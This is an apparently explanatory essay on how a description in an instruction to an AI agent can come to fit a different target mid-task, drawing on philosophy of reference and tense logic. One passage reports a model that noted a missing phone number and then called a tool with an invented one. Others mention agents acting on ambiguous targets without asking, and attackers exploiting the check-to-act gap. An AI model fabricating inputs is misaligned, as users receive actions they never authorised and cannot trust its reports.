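# Keeping track of what a descriptive goal refers to as the world changes mid-task

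## Instructions that name a target by description

People often identify the target of an instruction by a property rather than by name, as in "the newest report", "the cheapest flight" or "whoever is on call". Such a phrase is a description, and the thing that fits it at a given moment is its satisfier. An AI agent, a language model that works through a task by calling software tools, may need several steps and some minutes to carry out an instruction. During that time, a description can lose its satisfier or gain a new one, even though its wording stays the same.

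For example, at 09:00 a manager tells an agent, "send the newest report to whoever is on call", meaning the person whose shift it is to deal with urgent problems. The morning then goes as follows.

| Time | Event | Newest report | On call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The manager gives the instruction | A | Ana |
| 09:01 | The agent looks, and finds report A and Ana | A | Ana |
| 09:02 | The shift passes to Ben | A | Ben |
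| 09:03 | A colleague saves report B | B | Ben |
| 09:04 | The agent sends | B | Ben |
| 09:05 | A colleague saves report C | C | Ben |
| 09:06 | The recipient opens the message | C | Ben |

Both of the agent's findings were correct at 09:01. Three minutes later, a routine handover and file save had made them out of date.

### What a definite description requires

Philosophers call a phrase of the form "the F" a definite description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptions* (2004) notes that the class probably includes some phrases without "the", since "my father" amounts to "the father of me". Similarly, "whoever is on call" amounts to "the person on call", at least when only one person is on shift.

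Russell (1905), in *On Denoting*, argued that "the", used strictly, involves uniqueness, and that a sentence containing such a phrase makes a general claim about what the world contains. In modern notation, "the F is G" becomes:

∃x(Fx & ∀y(Fy → x=y) & Gx)

In words, something is F, nothing else is F, and that thing is G. Russell's example was the author of the novel *Waverley*. "The author of *Waverley* was a man" means that exactly one entity wrote *Waverley*, and that this entity was a man. Walter Scott, who wrote it, does not appear in the analysed sentence.

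Russell was analysing statements, and an instruction is neither true nor false, but his analysis still gives a test for whether someone has carried one out. The test is that exactly one report is newest, exactly one person is on call, and the agent has sent that report to that person. If nobody is on call, no message can pass the test, just as for Russell every statement of the form "the present King of France is so-and-so" is false. But the formula doesn't specify a time. "Is the newest report" is true of A at 09:01 and of B at 09:04, and F stands for that phrase without distinguishing between the two times.

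According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers and linguists reject the analysis and treat definite descriptions as referring to a thing, more or less as names do. The agent faces the same practical difficulty either way, because it has to find the thing before it can act on it.

### From description to identifier to action

To send a message to "whoever is on call", an agent has to turn that description into an identifier, a label that a system can use to find the target again, such as an account number or a file path. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* gives a two-step example, in which the agent calls search_user(name='jane'), gets a number back, and then calls send_message(id=12345). Anthropic's current guidance for tool builders, *define tools*, recommends that tools return stable identifiers for the agent to use in its next step.

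Binding is settling which particular thing a description will stand for in an action. The term comes from computing, where *Naming and Binding of Objects* (Saltzer, 1978) defined it as choosing a mapping from a name to a particular object. Saltzer also explained why computers need two sorts of name. A name meant for people should be easy to remember and may be ambiguous, because an interactive system can ask which object the person meant. A name meant for computation has to identify one object without asking. An agent receives the first sort from its user and must pass the second sort to its tools.

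One instruction may need several bindings. In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026) write an executed action as a = ⟨t, B̂, x⟩, where t is the tool, B̂ is the set of bindings the agent has made, and x is everything else, such as the text of a message. Their example, "send Alex the latest launch document", needs a person and a document. The 09:00 instruction needs a report and a recipient, and the agent can get either one wrong even if it chooses the right tool.

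Agents sometimes match a description to the wrong target even when nothing changes during the task. Suresh Babu and Indukuri ran five language models on 60 office tasks under six methods of tool use. No run used the wrong tool, but under the four methods that pushed the model to act, 24 to 26 percent of runs acted on the wrong person, document or event. Where the right target depended on a date or on recency, the rate was 90 to 100 percent. The researchers designed the tasks to cause confusion, so the figures are a poor guide to how often agents err in ordinary use, but they do show that choosing the right tool and choosing the right target are separate skills.

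An agent can also skip the search and make a value up. In *StateAlign*, Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, requests that lacked a piece of information the tool required. The model's reasoning identified the missing information in 95 percent of responses, but the model asked the user for it in only 65 percent. In one response, the model finished its reasoning by deciding to ask for a phone number, then called the tool with an invented one. Lu and colleagues built training cases to correct this. In some of them, the agent must look up an identifier first and earns no reward if it acts before doing so.

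If the lookup succeeds, the agent has Ana's account number, which doesn't show why she was chosen. In *On Denoting*, Russell wrote that there is "no backward road" from denotations to meaning, because endlessly many phrases pick out any one object. He was arguing against Frege's theory of meaning, but a similar point applies here. Account 12345 may belong at once to the person on call, the manager's deputy and the only Ana in the building. If the later steps use only the number, the message still goes to Ana after the 09:02 handover, and no tool reports an error.

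The check-to-act gap is the time between the agent's last look at the facts and its action, here the three minutes from 09:01 to 09:04. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes agents as normally assuming that nothing has changed between one step and the next. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) says the gap arises in web-browsing agents because a model can take seconds or longer to read a page and work out its next action, and because no operation checks a page and acts on it in a single indivisible step. Both papers are mainly about attackers who exploit the gap, but Ben's shift would have begun at 09:02 without one.

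Early binding fixes the target when the user gives the instruction or the agent first looks into it. Late binding fixes the target only when the agent acts. An agent that binds both the report and the recipient early sends A to Ana, while one that binds both late sends B to Ben. The two bindings are independent, so an agent could also bind the report early and the recipient late, and send A to Ben. A manager who had just finished report A and wanted someone on duty to read it would want this combination.

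Existing software offers both kinds, sometimes together. In *ContextNest* (2026), a scheme for managing the documents that agents read, a "floating" reference returns the latest published version of a document, while a "pinned" one returns the version recorded at a numbered checkpoint. PagerDuty, a service that alerts technical staff when something breaks, routinely handles the on-call half of the 09:00 case. Its *Escalation Policy Basics* explains that a customer can put either a specific user or a schedule on the escalation list. With a schedule, the alert goes to whoever is on call when the incident reaches that point in the list. PagerDuty takes a snapshot of the list when the incident begins and follows it until the incident closes, even if the customer edits the list in the meantime, so a single alert can involve an early-bound list and a late-bound person.

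### Five ways the facts can shift

Suppose an agent finds exactly one item that fits the description and records its identifier. By the time the agent acts, no items, one item or several may fit. If exactly one fits, it may be the original item or a different one, and the original may or may not have changed. Independently, the identifier may no longer refer to the original item.

The most common change is probably that the description comes to fit something else, as when Ben replaces Ana and B replaces A. In an undated post on PagerDuty's user forum, *Escallation policy upon shift change*, a customer says that overnight incidents go to a dummy account and stay there after the morning shift starts, until someone remembers to move them by hand. The customer wants them to pass automatically to the new person on duty, but acknowledges that this could be dangerous. By contrast, Palo Alto Networks'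 *Assign Active Incidents to Next Shift V2* reassigns open incidents to the people now on call, and an administrator can schedule it to run a few minutes after each shift change.

Sometimes nothing fits the description any more. For example, Ana's shift ends and a gap in the rota leaves nobody on call. PagerDuty skips the empty entry and assigns the incident to the next one that has somebody on call, but the 09:00 instruction doesn't include a rule for this case.

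A description can also fit several things. A team can set its rota so that "all members are on-call for each shift" (PagerDuty, *Shift-Based Schedules*). If such a shift began at 09:02, "whoever is on call" would refer to a whole group, and the agent would have to decide whether messaging one member was enough. A superlative such as "newest" is less likely to match more than one thing, but ties can still occur, for instance when two colleagues save reports in the same minute and the system records times only to the minute.

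The target of a description can change while still fitting the description. Suppose a colleague corrects a figure in a shared document, "the newest report", after the agent has read it. The document is still the newest report, but a summary that the agent wrote from the earlier text is now wrong. Looking up "the newest report" again would not expose the problem, because the lookup would identify the same document. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) treats this as a general hazard of tools, since each call gives the agent a snapshot that may be out of date as soon as anyone modifies the source.

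Finally, the identifier may now refer to something else. When a phone company reassigns a lapsed number, a text meant for an old friend can reach a stranger. Saltzer noted that computer systems with a limited supply of names, such as memory addresses or table positions, have to reuse them, and that many file systems let users attach an old name to a new object. He called bindings that change unpredictably between definition and use "unstable bindings". If the team in the 09:00 case saves each new report as latest.pdf, overwriting the last one, an agent that noted the path at 09:01 to keep report A as its target will send report B at 09:04.

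It is sometimes unclear whether a thing has changed or been replaced. *Referential Regimes* (2026), a philosophical paper on identity in records, argues that a thing can change role, location or state without becoming a different thing, and that a surviving label does not prove that the thing it labelled has survived. Whether latest.pdf at 09:03 is report A with new contents or a new report at the same path depends on what counts as the same report. The file system does not define this, so someone has to supply the criterion and justify it.

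### Three problems that look similar

A description can be ambiguous from the start. Suresh Babu and Indukuri count a phrase as ambiguous when more than one candidate remains plausible given the instruction and the state of the world, that is, when |C(m, S)| > 1, where m is the phrase, S the state and C the set of candidates. *EgoUseBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate websites, includes a task in which a user asks for the candy "right next to" a blue bag, and there is one on each side. One of four agents asked which side; the others added the left-hand candy to the cart without asking, and the automatic checker passed all four. The world does not change in this example, and a question at the start would have resolved the ambiguity. In the 09:00 case, each phrase has exactly one candidate at every minute from 09:00 to 09:06. The instruction is still arguably ambiguous because it is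 unclear which minute counts, but a test that inspects one state at a time will not detect this.

The 09:00 case also differs from one in which the user changes the instruction, because the manager sends no second message. If the manager wrote at 09:03, "make that last week's report", that would be a new order, and the agent would need to carry it out completely. Agents can fall short there too. *EgoUseBench* reports a run in which the agent acted on a revised request without fully revising what it had already done on the website.

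The third neighbour is a condition that lapses. "Book the 14:10 to Lisbon if the price is under 600" refers to one flight. If the fare climbs from 580 to 640 before the agent books, the flight is still the same, but the agent no longer has permission to book it. For this sort of failure, *StateWise* (2026) proposes that an agent check whether a recorded premise still holds for the current operation before relying on it. The passage of time alone can also change what an agent should do. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) studies agents that return to an old conversation containing a dated booking. The record remains accurate, but once the date has passed, the agent should stop helping the user prepare for the event. Neither situation involves a second flight or booking that could replace the first.

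The distinction between a change in which target fits the description and a lapsed condition depends partly on how the instruction is worded. "Book the cheapest flight under 600" makes the price limit part of the description, so if the fare rises, another flight may fit instead, or none may.

At 09:04, the agent has the report and recipient that fit the instruction at 09:01, but a different report and a different recipient fit it now. The agent could use the old pair, the new pair or a mixture, or it could stop or ask the manager. The instruction doesn't specify which. The manager may have meant Ana in particular or whoever held the shift, and "newest" could mean newest when the manager asked, when the agent looked, when it sent the report, or when the recipient read it, by which time the newest report is C. Which report should the agent send, to whom, and on what basis?

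## Did the speaker mean a particular thing or whatever fits?

Which report the manager wanted depends partly on how the manager used the words. A speaker can say "the newest report" to point to a report they have in mind, or to ask for whatever report is newest. Donnellan drew this distinction in *Reference and Definite Descriptions* (1966), and one of his examples is a command.

### One order, two uses

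Suppose someone says, "Bring me the book on the table", wanting a particular book and mentioning the table only to help the hearer find it. The hearer finds the table bare but sees a book lying beside it. The hearer can bring that book and ask whether it is the one the speaker meant. If it is, in Donnellan's view, the hearer has fulfilled the order, even though there was no book on the table.

Now suppose the speaker gives the same order after hearing that someone has laid a book on a prize antique table, where nobody should put anything. If the table is bare, nobody can obey the order. It would make no sense to bring a book from the floor and ask if it was the one the speaker meant, because the speaker meant only whichever book was on the table.

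Donnellan called the description's use referential when the speaker wants a particular book, and attributive in the antique table case. In referential use, the speaker uses the description to draw attention to a thing, and a name or another description would generally do as well. In attributive use, the speaker is talking about whatever has the property, so the property is essential.

The distinction applies to statements too. Someone who finds Smith's battered body, with no idea who killed him, might say, "Smith's murderer is insane". Someone watching Jones behave oddly while on trial for the killing might use the same sentence to refer to Jones. If Smith killed himself, the person who found the body has called nobody insane, but the person in court has still called Jones insane, and Jones could reasonably object.

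Donnellan argued against both Russell and the British philosopher P. F. Strawson. Strawson held that a statement about "the F" is neither true nor false if nothing is F.

1. A speaker can use the same sentence, with the same description in it, referentially on one occasion and attributively on another.
2. If nothing fits a description used attributively, the speaker has said nothing true, and nobody can obey the speaker's order.
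3. If nothing fits a description used referentially, the speaker may still have said something true about a particular thing, and a hearer may still obey the order.
4. Russell and Strawson each give only one account of what follows when nothing fits.
5. So neither account is right for both uses, and whether a description refers depends on the speaker's intentions on that occasion.

Donnellan thought that the sentence's grammar and the meanings of its words were the same in both uses. To explain the difference between the uses, he suggested that the sentence might be "pragmatically ambiguous". He admitted that these were intuitions and that he had no argument for them.

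### Kripke's reply, and Searle's

In 1977, the American philosopher Saul Kripke replied that Donnellan's cases do not refute Russell. He started from the fact that people often mean something other than what their words mean. In one of his examples, repeated in the University of Notre Dame lecture notes *Kripke on Donnellan*, someone says that the police are around the corner and means that it is time to leave. Kripke applied the same distinction to reference. A description's semantic referent is the thing its words pick out, given their meaning. The speaker's referent is the thing the speaker wants to talk about and believes the words pick out. Smit (2018) explains in *Speaker's reference, semantic reference and public reference* that Kripke took Donnellan's misdescription cases to be cases in which these two referents differ.

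On this view, a description has one meaning, whichever way the speaker uses it. Kripke supported this by comparing descriptions with names. Two people see Smith in the distance and mistake him for Jones, and one remarks that Jones is raking the leaves. The speaker is talking about Smith, yet nobody concludes that "Jones" has a second meaning on which it stands for Smith. Kripke saw no more need for a second meaning when the mistake involves a description. This is a reply to the third premise, since a speaker can convey something true about a particular thing without the sentence itself being true of that thing.

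Searle (1979), in *Referential and attributive*, thought that people often made this sort of objection but never in a fully satisfactory form. In his version, the speaker refers to something in both uses, and the uses differ only in how fully the speaker's words express what he or she intends. If "the book on the table" failed, someone who wants a particular book could go on to say "the one I was reading this morning". The owner of the antique table has no other description to offer, because the words already express everything the owner intends.

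Alfred MacKay, another critic, thought Donnellan gave the speaker too much freedom. Woodfield (2019) summarises the objection in *On Referring Referentially*, a paper in a student philosophy journal. If a description need not fit its target, any words could refer to anything, as they do for Humpty Dumpty. But when a book and a rock are both on a table, nobody can refer to the book as "the rock on the table". Woodfield proposes that the words must fit the intended thing better than anything else in the context. This allows a speaker to use an inaccurate description to refer to a book beside a bare table, but rules out MacKay's example.

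### Obeying the order and serving its point

Suppose the hearer brings the book from beside the bare table, which is the one the speaker wanted. According to Donnellan, the hearer has obeyed the order. Someone who follows Kripke can say that the hearer served the order's purpose without strictly obeying it, since the order was for a book on the table. The difference matters to anyone judging the result. An automatic checker that compared the book with the order's wording would record a failure, even though the speaker would be satisfied.

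Both sides accept that the speaker wanted the book beside the table, so a helpful hearer brings that book whichever side is right. Leth (2020), in *Speaker's Referent and Semantic Referent in Interpretive Interaction*, argues that Kripke's distinction between speaker's reference and semantic reference does not apply between a speaker and a hearer, because hearers are always concerned with the speaker's reference.

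But a hearer has to infer the speaker's intentions from evidence. Smit's term "public reference" means the object the speaker appears to be referring to, judging by the cues publicly available when they speak. For someone fetching a book, the cues might include a glance or an earlier remark. For the agent in the 09:00 case, they would include the rest of the conversation and perhaps a record of which files the manager had just opened.

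When the use is attributive, too, an order's purpose can be fulfilled without the order being obeyed. If someone else clears the antique table before the hearer arrives, the hearer has no book to bring, but the table is clear, as the owner wanted.

### When the description fitted and then stopped fitting

In Donnellan's example, the description never fitted. Suppose instead that an atlas is on the table at noon, when the speaker says, "Bring me the book on the table". At 12:02 someone puts the atlas back on its shelf and leaves a dictionary in its place. The hearer reaches the table at 12:03.

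If the speaker was using the description referentially, the atlas is still the book the speaker meant. Donnellan wrote that in referential use there is a right thing to pick out, and that its being right "is not simply a function of its fitting the description". His view allows the right book to be one that was never on the table, so it also allows one that was there earlier but no longer is. Kripke's reply doesn't undermine this, since at noon the atlas was both the speaker's referent and the semantic referent.

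"Bring the atlas" follows from "the speaker meant the atlas" only if the speaker still wants it. Donnellan could assume this in his example because nothing happened between the order and the search. Here someone has shelved the atlas, perhaps because the speaker had finished with it. If someone had burned the atlas instead, it would still be the book the speaker meant, but nobody could bring it. Donnellan noticed a similar limit in a case where someone mistakes a distant rock for a man with a walking stick and asks whether he is the professor of history. In Donnellan's view, the speaker has referred to the rock, but the question has no straightforward answer when asked about a rock.

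The hearer is also less likely to notice a problem. In Donnellan's example, the hearer sees a bare table, so they look around and ask. At 12:03, the hearer finds exactly one book on the table, as expected. Woodfield's rule would mislead a hearer who applied it then, because the words now fit the dictionary better than the atlas. To get the atlas, the hearer would have to apply the rule to the room as it was at noon. Similarly, an agent that first looks for "the newest report" at 09:04 finds report B and has no sign that there was ever another candidate.

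Less of Donnellan's analysis carries over to attributive use. He concluded that nobody could obey the order because no book fitted the description, but now one does. Being on the table is still what makes a book the right one, but the atlas was there at noon and the dictionary is there at 12:03. Donnellan's wording does not decide between them, because he ruled out bringing a book "which was never on the table", and both have been on it. Choosing one requires a new premise about when the book has to be on the table.

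| What the hearer finds | If the speaker meant a particular book | If the speaker meant whatever is on the table |
|---|---|---|
| A bare table, with the intended book beside it all along | Bring the book beside the table | Nobody can obey |
| A bare table, which had the atlas on it at noon | Bring the atlas, if the speaker still wants it | The atlas if noon counts; nothing if 12:03 counts |
| The dictionary in place of the atlas | Bring the atlas, if the speaker still wants it | The atlas if noon counts; the dictionary if 12:03 counts |

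### How a hearer can tell

Donnellan argued that a speaker can use a description attributively, to mean whoever fits it, even while believing that a particular person does. So even if the manager knew at 09:00 that Ana was on call, "whoever is on call" need not have meant Ana. Suppose everyone at Jones's trial, including the speaker, believes that Jones killed Smith. The speaker says that Smith's murderer is insane, and explains that anyone who killed a person in such a horrible way must be. If the killer turns out to be someone else, who is insane, the speaker can claim to have been right, because they meant whoever killed Smith.

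A speaker can also refer to someone with a description that the speaker believes doesn't fit. For example, a visitor who regards the man on the throne as a usurper may still ask the man's followers, "Is the king in his countinghouse?" and succeed in referring to that man.

A better test is whether the speaker would accept a different label for the target. Kronfeld (1986), in *Donnellan's Distinction and a Computational Model of Reference*, gives the example "New York needs more policemen". The speaker could replace "New York" with "the Big Apple", but not with "the city hosting the 1986 ACL conference", which would suggest that the conference had something to do with the need for police. Kronfeld calls a description functionally relevant if it helps the hearer know what the speaker is talking about, and conversationally relevant if the property it mentions also matters to the message. If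 a description is only functionally relevant, any other that works equally well can replace it.

The test needs care when the speaker believes that two labels apply to the same person or thing. At 09:00 the manager might have accepted "send it to Ana" only because Ana was on call. A better test is whether the manager would still accept "Ana" if she turned out not to be on call. If so, the manager meant Ana in particular.

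A hearer can also ask whether the speaker could have said which person or thing they meant. A manager who has not seen the rota is unlikely to have meant Ana. Donnellan agreed that a speaker who cannot pick out the target is probably not using the description referentially, though he thought other evidence could override this presumption. Being able to pick out the target is weaker evidence that the speaker meant it in particular. The speaker at the trial could easily have named Jones but was still talking about whoever killed Smith.

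The reason for the order is often the best evidence, because it can distinguish cases in which the speaker has the same beliefs. At the trial, a speaker who points to Jones's behaviour in court is talking about Jones, while one who points to the brutality of the killing is talking about the murderer. Similarly, if the manager wants someone to deal with an urgent fault described in the report, the recipient has to be on call. If the manager is sending it because Ana asked for the figures the day before, her shift is irrelevant. Knowing the reason also gives the hearer some guidance on what to do after a change, which the other tests do not. However, people often give orders without stating their reasons.

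Sometimes the speaker's reason depends on a property they did not mention. Kronfeld imagines a police investigator, John, who finds Smith's body and clear fingerprints on the weapon, and says, "The man whose fingerprints these are, whoever he is, is insane". John is talking about Smith's murderer. If the prints belong to someone else, he hasn't called that person insane, but he has no particular suspect in mind either. An order can work the same way. If a manager says, "send it to the person named on the whiteboard", and nobody has updated the whiteboard since yesterday, the manager probably wants it sent to whoever is on call, not to the person named there or to any individual they had in mind. So a hearer should ask which property the reason depends on.

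Wording can also help show which use was meant. Donnellan thought that "Point out the man who is drinking my martini" could probably only be attributive, but was less sure that any sentence allowed only a referential use. In the 09:00 instruction, "whoever is on call" suggests the attributive use, while "the newest report" could be either, so one instruction can contain both uses. If the evidence doesn't settle which use was meant, the agent has to act on its best guess or ask.

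### Kronfeld's computer model

Kronfeld, at the research institute SRI International, tried to build the distinction into a program that could plan what to say. He first argued that the two usual criteria for it do not agree. Under one, a description is used referentially if it need not fit the intended target. Under the other, it is used referentially if the speaker has a particular object in mind. John's remark about the fingerprints meets only the first criterion.

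"Having an object in mind" is also ambiguous. It can mean knowing who or what the thing is, or using the description as a rigid expression, one that stands for the same individual in every possible situation. A speaker can use a description rigidly without knowing who the individual is. Kronfeld therefore replaced Donnellan's single distinction with three independent ones and assigned each to a different part of the model.

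| Question | Part of the model |
|---|---|
| Does the speaker know the object? | Database of representations |
| Does the speaker want the hearer to think of the object under a particular description? | Planner |
| Must the words used actually fit the intended object? | Generator that chooses the words |

The database stores what Kronfeld called individuating sets. Each is the largest set of terms that an agent believes refer to the same object. John's set for the killer contains "Smith's murderer" and "the man whose fingerprints these are". The sets record beliefs, so they can be wrong. Oedipus had separate sets for his mother and his wife, who were the same woman. A set can also contain terms for two different people.

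The planner then decides whether the hearer needs to think of the object in a particular way. If so, a description becomes conversationally relevant. Kronfeld used this to explain why the speaker's referent and the semantic referent have to coincide in attributive use, a question he thought Kripke and Searle had left open. He argued that the speaker intends the description to count towards the meaning of the whole remark, so the remark fails if the description does. When a description is only functionally relevant, the context may still make the target clear even if the description fails.

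Only part of this design was running in 1986. A program called BERTRAND read a small subset of English statements, built individuating sets from them, and used the sets to answer questions. Kronfeld planned to add the speaker's intentions later. In a 1988 technical note, *Donnellan's Distinction As An Adequacy Test For A Referring Model*, he called his analysis of the distinction a first step towards a full model.

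BERTRAND's rules also show a problem with storing descriptions without times. If a user told it that one expression "is" another, it put both in the same set and applied transitivity, so if R₁ and R₃ stand for the same object, and so do R₃ and R₂, then R₁ and R₂ do too. If a user enters "Ana is the person on call" and, after the handover, "Ben is the person on call", these rules alone imply that Ana and Ben are the same person.

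Kronfeld knew that the same words don't always refer to the same object, since two uses of "the man" may be about different men. BERTRAND therefore kept a list of the objects under discussion and matched each new phrase to the first object whose stored information fitted it. That would not fix the handover, because Ana's stored information still includes being on call. The paper describes no step for withdrawing a description that is no longer true.

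Barnden (1992), reviewing Kronfeld's book *Reference and Computation*, found the three-way analysis useful but thought the book said too little about the representations people actually use when they communicate. Barnden doubted, for instance, that ordinary speakers intend anything as technical as a rigid designator. He suggested the plainer claim that the speaker intends to pick out a specific thing without implying that any particular property of it matters. The hearer's tests above require only this claim. Barnden also objected to the book's concentration on physical objects, which left aside harder targets such as "the presidency".

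Later work on generating descriptions adopted only part of Kronfeld's scheme. *Computational Interpretations of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions* (Dale and Reiter, 1995) covers only descriptions whose sole purpose is to identify something for the hearer. It requires a description to fit the target and nothing else in the "context set", the things the hearer is currently attending to. By that standard, "the book on the table" is a good description of the atlas at noon but not three minutes later.

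### When must the thing fit?

Referential use doesn't always call for early binding, nor does attributive use always call for late binding. Suppose the manager says "the newest report" while thinking of one they finished last night, unaware that a colleague saved report A at 08:50. An agent that looks up the newest report at 09:00 and keeps the result will send A, which is not the report the manager meant. Early binding protects the agent from later changes, but it can't correct a description that was already wrong when the manager used it.

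A description used attributively can be about whatever fits it at the time of speaking or at any other time. Donnellan imagines someone in 1960 predicting that "the Republican candidate for president in 1964" will be a conservative. The candidate turned out to be Barry Goldwater, but the speaker did not know that and was not referring to him. The speaker meant whoever would fit the description four years later, as the date in it makes clear.

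The phrase "the book on the table" doesn't specify a time. If the owner wants to protect the antique table from scratches, the hearer should remove whatever book is there when they arrive, which is the dictionary. If the owner wants to find out who left a book there before noon, the hearer should bring the book that was there then, the atlas, because it may have a name inside the cover. In both cases the owner means whatever book fits the description and has no particular book in mind.

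## The moment at which a description is evaluated

To state exactly when a thing has to fit a description, we can treat the description as a function, d, that takes a time and returns whatever fits at that time. The 09:00 instruction contains two such functions, r for "the newest report" and p for "whoever is on call". Here, r(09:00) is report A and r(09:04) is report B, while p(09:00) is Ana and p(09:04) is Ben.

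Russell's analysis gives this function once F has a time attached. The value of d(t) is x when x is the only thing that is F at time t. If nothing is F at t, or several things are, d has no value at t. *Definite Descriptions and Hybrid Tense Logic* (Indrzejczak and Zawidzki, 2024) puts the same condition into a logic of tense and tests it on Russell's king of France, using a model with five moments. At two moments "the king is bald" is true, but of different kings. At a third, the king has hair. At the remaining two there is no king, so "the king is bald" and "the king is someone who is not bald" are both false.

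### Four readings of an order

An order of the form "do this to the D" does not specify which value of d the agent should use. It has at least four readings, which give different results in the 09:00 case.

| Reading | Relevant time | What the agent has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Act on d(instruction time) | 09:00 | Send A to Ana |
| Act on d(action time) | 09:04 | Send B to Ben |
| Make the result true of d(completion time) | 09:06 | Ben has C when he opens the message |
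| Keep the result true of d(t) throughout an interval | 09:00 to 09:06 | Ana has A at first; Ben has A from 09:02, B from 09:03 and C from 09:05 |

For the first reading, the agent has to treat its 09:01 lookup as if it had been made at 09:00. This works here only because nothing changed during that minute.

The third reading looks odd for a message, because at 09:04 nobody has saved report C yet. The agent could still satisfy it by sending a link that opens whichever report is newest. For other orders, the third reading is the natural one. Someone who says "build the tallest tower in the city" wants the tower to be the tallest when it is finished. If a rival builds a taller one in the meantime, the builders have to go higher. The first reading makes no sense here, since the tower does not exist when the person gives the order.

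Under the fourth reading, the agent must keep delivering reports instead of sending just one. The instruction "Keep the person on call supplied with the newest report" would require this, but a careful agent would not normally infer it from the word "send".

Each of the two descriptions can independently take any of the three single-moment readings, which gives nine combinations. That morning, the nine combinations result in six different deliveries.

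### De re, de dicto and the mayor of Kenai

Philosophers have long discussed a similar choice in reports of what people want. *Desires, Scope and Tense* (Graff, 2003) examines the sentence "Harry wants to meet the mayor of Kenai". Understood de re ("about the thing"), it means Harry wants to meet a particular person who is in fact the mayor, whether or not Harry knows that. Understood de dicto ("about what is said"), it means Harry wants to meet the mayor, whoever that turns out to be.

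The usual explanation is a difference of scope, meaning how much of the sentence an expression governs. On Russell's analysis, "the mayor of Kenai" can govern the whole sentence or only the clause about what Harry wants. Graff adds that wanting usually concerns the future. If the sentence contains a hidden operator, FUTURE, the description has three possible positions:

1. [the mayor of Kenai] x: Harry wants FUTURE: Harry meets x.
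2. Harry wants [the mayor of Kenai] x: FUTURE: Harry meets x.
3. Harry wants FUTURE [the mayor of Kenai] x: Harry meets x.

Suppose Williams is the mayor today and will leave office next month. In the first version, Harry wants to meet Williams in particular. In the second, he wants to meet today's mayor, whoever that is, so meeting Williams next year would still satisfy him. In the third, he wants to meet whoever is mayor at the time of the meeting, and next year that will no longer be Williams.

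The second and third versions are both de dicto but require different meetings, so neither a de dicto reading nor attributive use implies late binding.

Graff also shows that "whoever that is" is weak evidence for a de dicto reading. In one of her examples, a friend praises a new car without naming the make, and the listener wants a car of the same make, "whatever that is". The listener wants that particular make, whether or not the friend still owns one later. The phrase "whatever that is" shows only that the listener doesn't know what the make is called. Similarly, a manager who spoke to a capable stranger on the phone at 08:55 might say "whoever is on call" and mean that person, only because the manager doesn't know their name.

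### Rigid across times, rigid across situations

Kripke called an expression a rigid designator if it stands for the same thing in every possible situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators* contrasts "Hesperus", a name for Venus, with "the brightest non-lunar object in the evening sky". The description actually picks out Venus, but in some possible situations it picks out Mars, while "Hesperus" stands for Venus in all of them. This claim is about the name as people actually use it, since they could have given it to something else.

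The philosopher David Kaplan invented a word, "dthat", that turns any description into a rigid term. "Dthat [the person on call]" refers to whoever fits the description in the situation where the speaker uses it, and it keeps referring to that person no matter who fits the description later. At 09:00, "the person on call" and "dthat [the person on call]" both pick out Ana, but they can pick out different people at another time or in another possible situation. An agent that looks up Ana's account number at 09:01 and keeps it is treating "whoever is on call" as if "dthat" stood in front of it.

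Dthat fixes what the speaker's words or gestures pick out, which may not be what the speaker had in mind. Kaplan imagined pointing behind him, without looking, at the spot where a picture of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had long hung, and saying that it showed one of the greatest philosophers of the twentieth century. Unknown to him, someone had replaced it with a picture of the American politician Spiro Agnew. Kaplan held that he would have said something false about Agnew's picture, although his hearers might well guess what he meant. Early binding has the same limit, as with the manager who said "the newest report" while thinking of the one they finished last night.

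An expression can be rigid across times without being rigid across possible situations, and the reverse.

| Expression | Same person at other times? | Same person in other possible situations? |
|---|---|---|
| "Ana", or "dthat [the person on call]" | Yes | Yes |
| "The person on call at 09:00 on 4 May" | Yes | No |
| "The actual person on call" | No | Yes |
| "The person on call" | No | No |

The dated description picks out Ana whenever anyone uses it. But if Ana had swapped shifts with a colleague, it would have picked out the colleague. The third row follows Graff's treatment of "the ACTUAL mayor of Kenai". While Williams is mayor, this phrase picks him out even when the speaker is discussing a situation in which someone else won the election. It stops picking him out once he leaves office. An instruction to use "the actual person on call" would therefore not help an agent choose between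 Ana and Ben.

Adding a date to a description helps fix what it refers to. *Non-Rigid Designators in Modal and Temporal Free Description Logics (Extended Version)* (2024) gives "KR 2024", the name of one year's meeting of a conference, as a term that can be rigid across times. If the rota keeps its history, an agent can ask at 09:04 who was on call at 09:00 and still get Ana. A description can also take the place of the date. Indrzejczak and Zawidzki extend their logic with phrases that pick out a time, such as "the moment in which this accident took place". With such a phrase, a manager can ask for the person who was on call when the accident happened without knowing when that was.

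### Storing the thing or storing the time

A formal language can distinguish the first two readings by the order of two operators. One of them comes from dynamic logic, a logic for reasoning about programs. The assignment operator [x := d] stores the present value of d in the variable x. Cohen, Tang and Wang (2021) use it in a logic of knowledge, where a name can stand for different things in different situations but a variable keeps its value. Their rule also works for time, if moments take the place of situations:

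- [x := d]φ is true at time t if φ is true at t when x has the value d(t).
- Eventually φ is true at t if φ is true at some later time.

Let Send(x) mean that the agent is sending the report to x. There are two ways to order the operators:

- [x := p] eventually Send(x)
- eventually [x := p] Send(x)

Evaluating the first formula at 09:00 stores p(09:00), which is Ana, in x, so the formula is true if the agent sends the report to Ana at any later time. Evaluating the second formula selects a later time t before storing p(t), so the formula is true if the agent sends the report at t to the person on call at t. If the agent sends the report at 09:04, only the first formula is true if it goes to Ana, and only the second is true if it goes to Ben. If the agent sends it to Ana at 09:01, before the handover, both are true.

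Cohen and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which an agent cannot tell which of two situations it is in. The name a stands for a different thing in each situation, but in both that thing has property P. The agent therefore knows that a has P, but there is no particular thing that it knows to have P. Similarly, if the staff pass a phone along at each handover, the person on call always has the phone, although no single person has it all day.

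The order of the operators matters only if d changes. Cohen and colleagues write a formula that is true when a name is rigid for the knower, and its counterpart for time is:

[x := d] always [y := d] x = y

Early and late binding always give the same result if whatever fits the description now will also fit it at every later time. An agent needs this condition to hold only until it acts, but usually cannot know in advance that it will hold.

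The fourth reading has a similar pair of formulas. Suppose a bodyguard has the order "guard the mayor", and m is "the mayor".

- [x := m] always Guard(x)
- always [x := m] Guard(x)

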